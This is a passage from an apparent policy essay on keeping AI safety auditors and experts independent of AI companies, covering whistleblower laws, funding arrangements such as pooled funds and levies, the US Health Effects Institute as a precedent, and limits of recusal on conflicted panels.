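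The audit also checks only whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The public gets a redacted report, and state officials may see only that version too. DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report.

Whistleblower laws address another form of dependence, employees' fear of being fired. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk much more broadly than human extinction, starting at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees who suffer retaliation can sue, seek a court order to stop it and recover legal fees. Illinois has similar protections, and employees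 there can also use the attorney general's hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

These laws protect employees who report to government authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but don't give the same protection to those who talk to METR or a journalist. SB 53 might therefore have done little for the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after a dispute over contact with an outside safety organisation, whichever account of the dispute is right. The laws also don't protect employees against a fall in the value of their own shares, which could happen if a report frightens investors.

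### Money at arm's length

Funders can keep paying experts but let someone else choose them. The usual arrangements for doing this differ in who might still influence the expert.

| Arrangement | What it cuts | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | A donor's power to reward or punish one grantee | Donors can leave, and may choose who runs the fund | Committees may prefer safe projects |
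| Company levy | A company's power to stop paying | Companies can lobby to change the levy | Needs a law or an industry agreement |
| Government institute | Reliance on companies and philanthropists for pay | Ministers' priorities and company-controlled access | Public salaries are far below the labs' |
| Public research grant | Private funders' choice of topic | Universities' ties to companies | Slow decisions and small sums |

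Pooling works best when the fund doesn't depend heavily on any one donor and the donors want different things. If four AI companies supply a fund, researchers have no reason to flatter any one of them but may still avoid alarming all four. Tucker and colleagues want governments to fund the UN panel through a pool too, so that nobody can trace one country's money to a particular report.

A levy of just 0.1% on Anthropic alone would raise $65 million a year at the company's reported rate of revenue in August 2026. But if income from the levy rises with sales, its recipients benefit when the industry grows. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill avoids this by splitting the state's estimated cost of running the law among large developers. That money pays for administration, not research or audits, though the same formula could fund either.

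Governments can fund large institutes of their own. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its public budget protects it from pressure by companies, but ministers can still change what it studies. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers could still reach honest conclusions about cyberattacks and dangerous weapons while saying little about discrimination.

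The best precedent for shared funding is the US Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm done by air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have funded it in roughly equal shares since 1980. A committee of scientists, not the funders, selects the studies and oversees them, and a second committee that had no part in the selection reviews the results. The institute publishes both welcome and unwelcome findings, and doesn't recommend policies.

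The Health Effects Institute faced its hardest test over two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the studies when it tightened its particle limits in 1997, and industry groups disputed them. The institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team confirmed the link, a result that went against the interests of the car makers who had paid for half the work.

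Two years later, researchers funded by the institute found that a software setting had inflated their own estimate of how many more people die on polluted days. The correction lowered the estimated increase in deaths for a standard rise in particles from 0.41% to 0.27%. This time the result favoured industry, and the institute published it too. Two cases can't prove that the institute is unbiased, but a body controlled by either funder would probably have tried to avoid one of them.

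An AI version might not work as well. A regulator and an industry make good joint funders because they fear opposite mistakes. A government that sees its AI companies as an asset in a race with China may instead share their wish for reassuring results, and its money would then do little to balance theirs. The reanalysis also took about three years, and several generations of AI models would be replaced in that time. The institute could study pollution without a car maker's permission, but an AI institute would need a legal right of access as well as money.

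### Who would be left?

Strict independence rules could exclude the people who know most about frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues say that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies developing it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI.

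The number of experts a rule excludes depends on what counts as a tie. In the Grey Hoodie study, 88% of the AI professors whose history was known had some past or present link to a large technology company, so a ban on every link would leave about one in eight. A ban on recent ties would exclude far fewer if AI research resembles social media research, where 21% of authors in leading journals had a recent tie. Most of those excluded would be prominent, but a panel can do without some prominent experts if its members are competent to judge the evidence.

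Knowledge of unreleased models is harder to replace, because hardly anyone has it without a lab's consent. It is better here to separate giving evidence from judging it, as IARC does. Similarly, in US air accident investigations, the manufacturer helps establish the facts because it knows the aircraft best, but government investigators decide the cause. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version for AI audits, in which someone who has recently left a lab could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

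This keeps the expertise, but the judges can still be misled if all their facts come from one witness with a stake in the outcome. They need a second source, such as the company's original records or a former employee. IARC has less difficulty with this because it relies mainly on published studies, which its members can read for themselves.

Recusal, in which members with a conflict sit out a decision, also works better for questions about one company than for questions about the whole industry. Suppose a panel of 12 has three members with ties to OpenAI, three with ties to Anthropic, three with ties to Google and three with no company ties. If the question is whether an OpenAI model is safe to release, the three with OpenAI ties can step aside, but six of the remaining nine have ties to competitors and might gain from a harsh verdict. If the question is whether governments should halt the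 development of more powerful AI, all nine members with company ties have a stake in the answer. Recusal would leave only three members, and they have a stake too if a donor who fears catastrophe pays their salaries.
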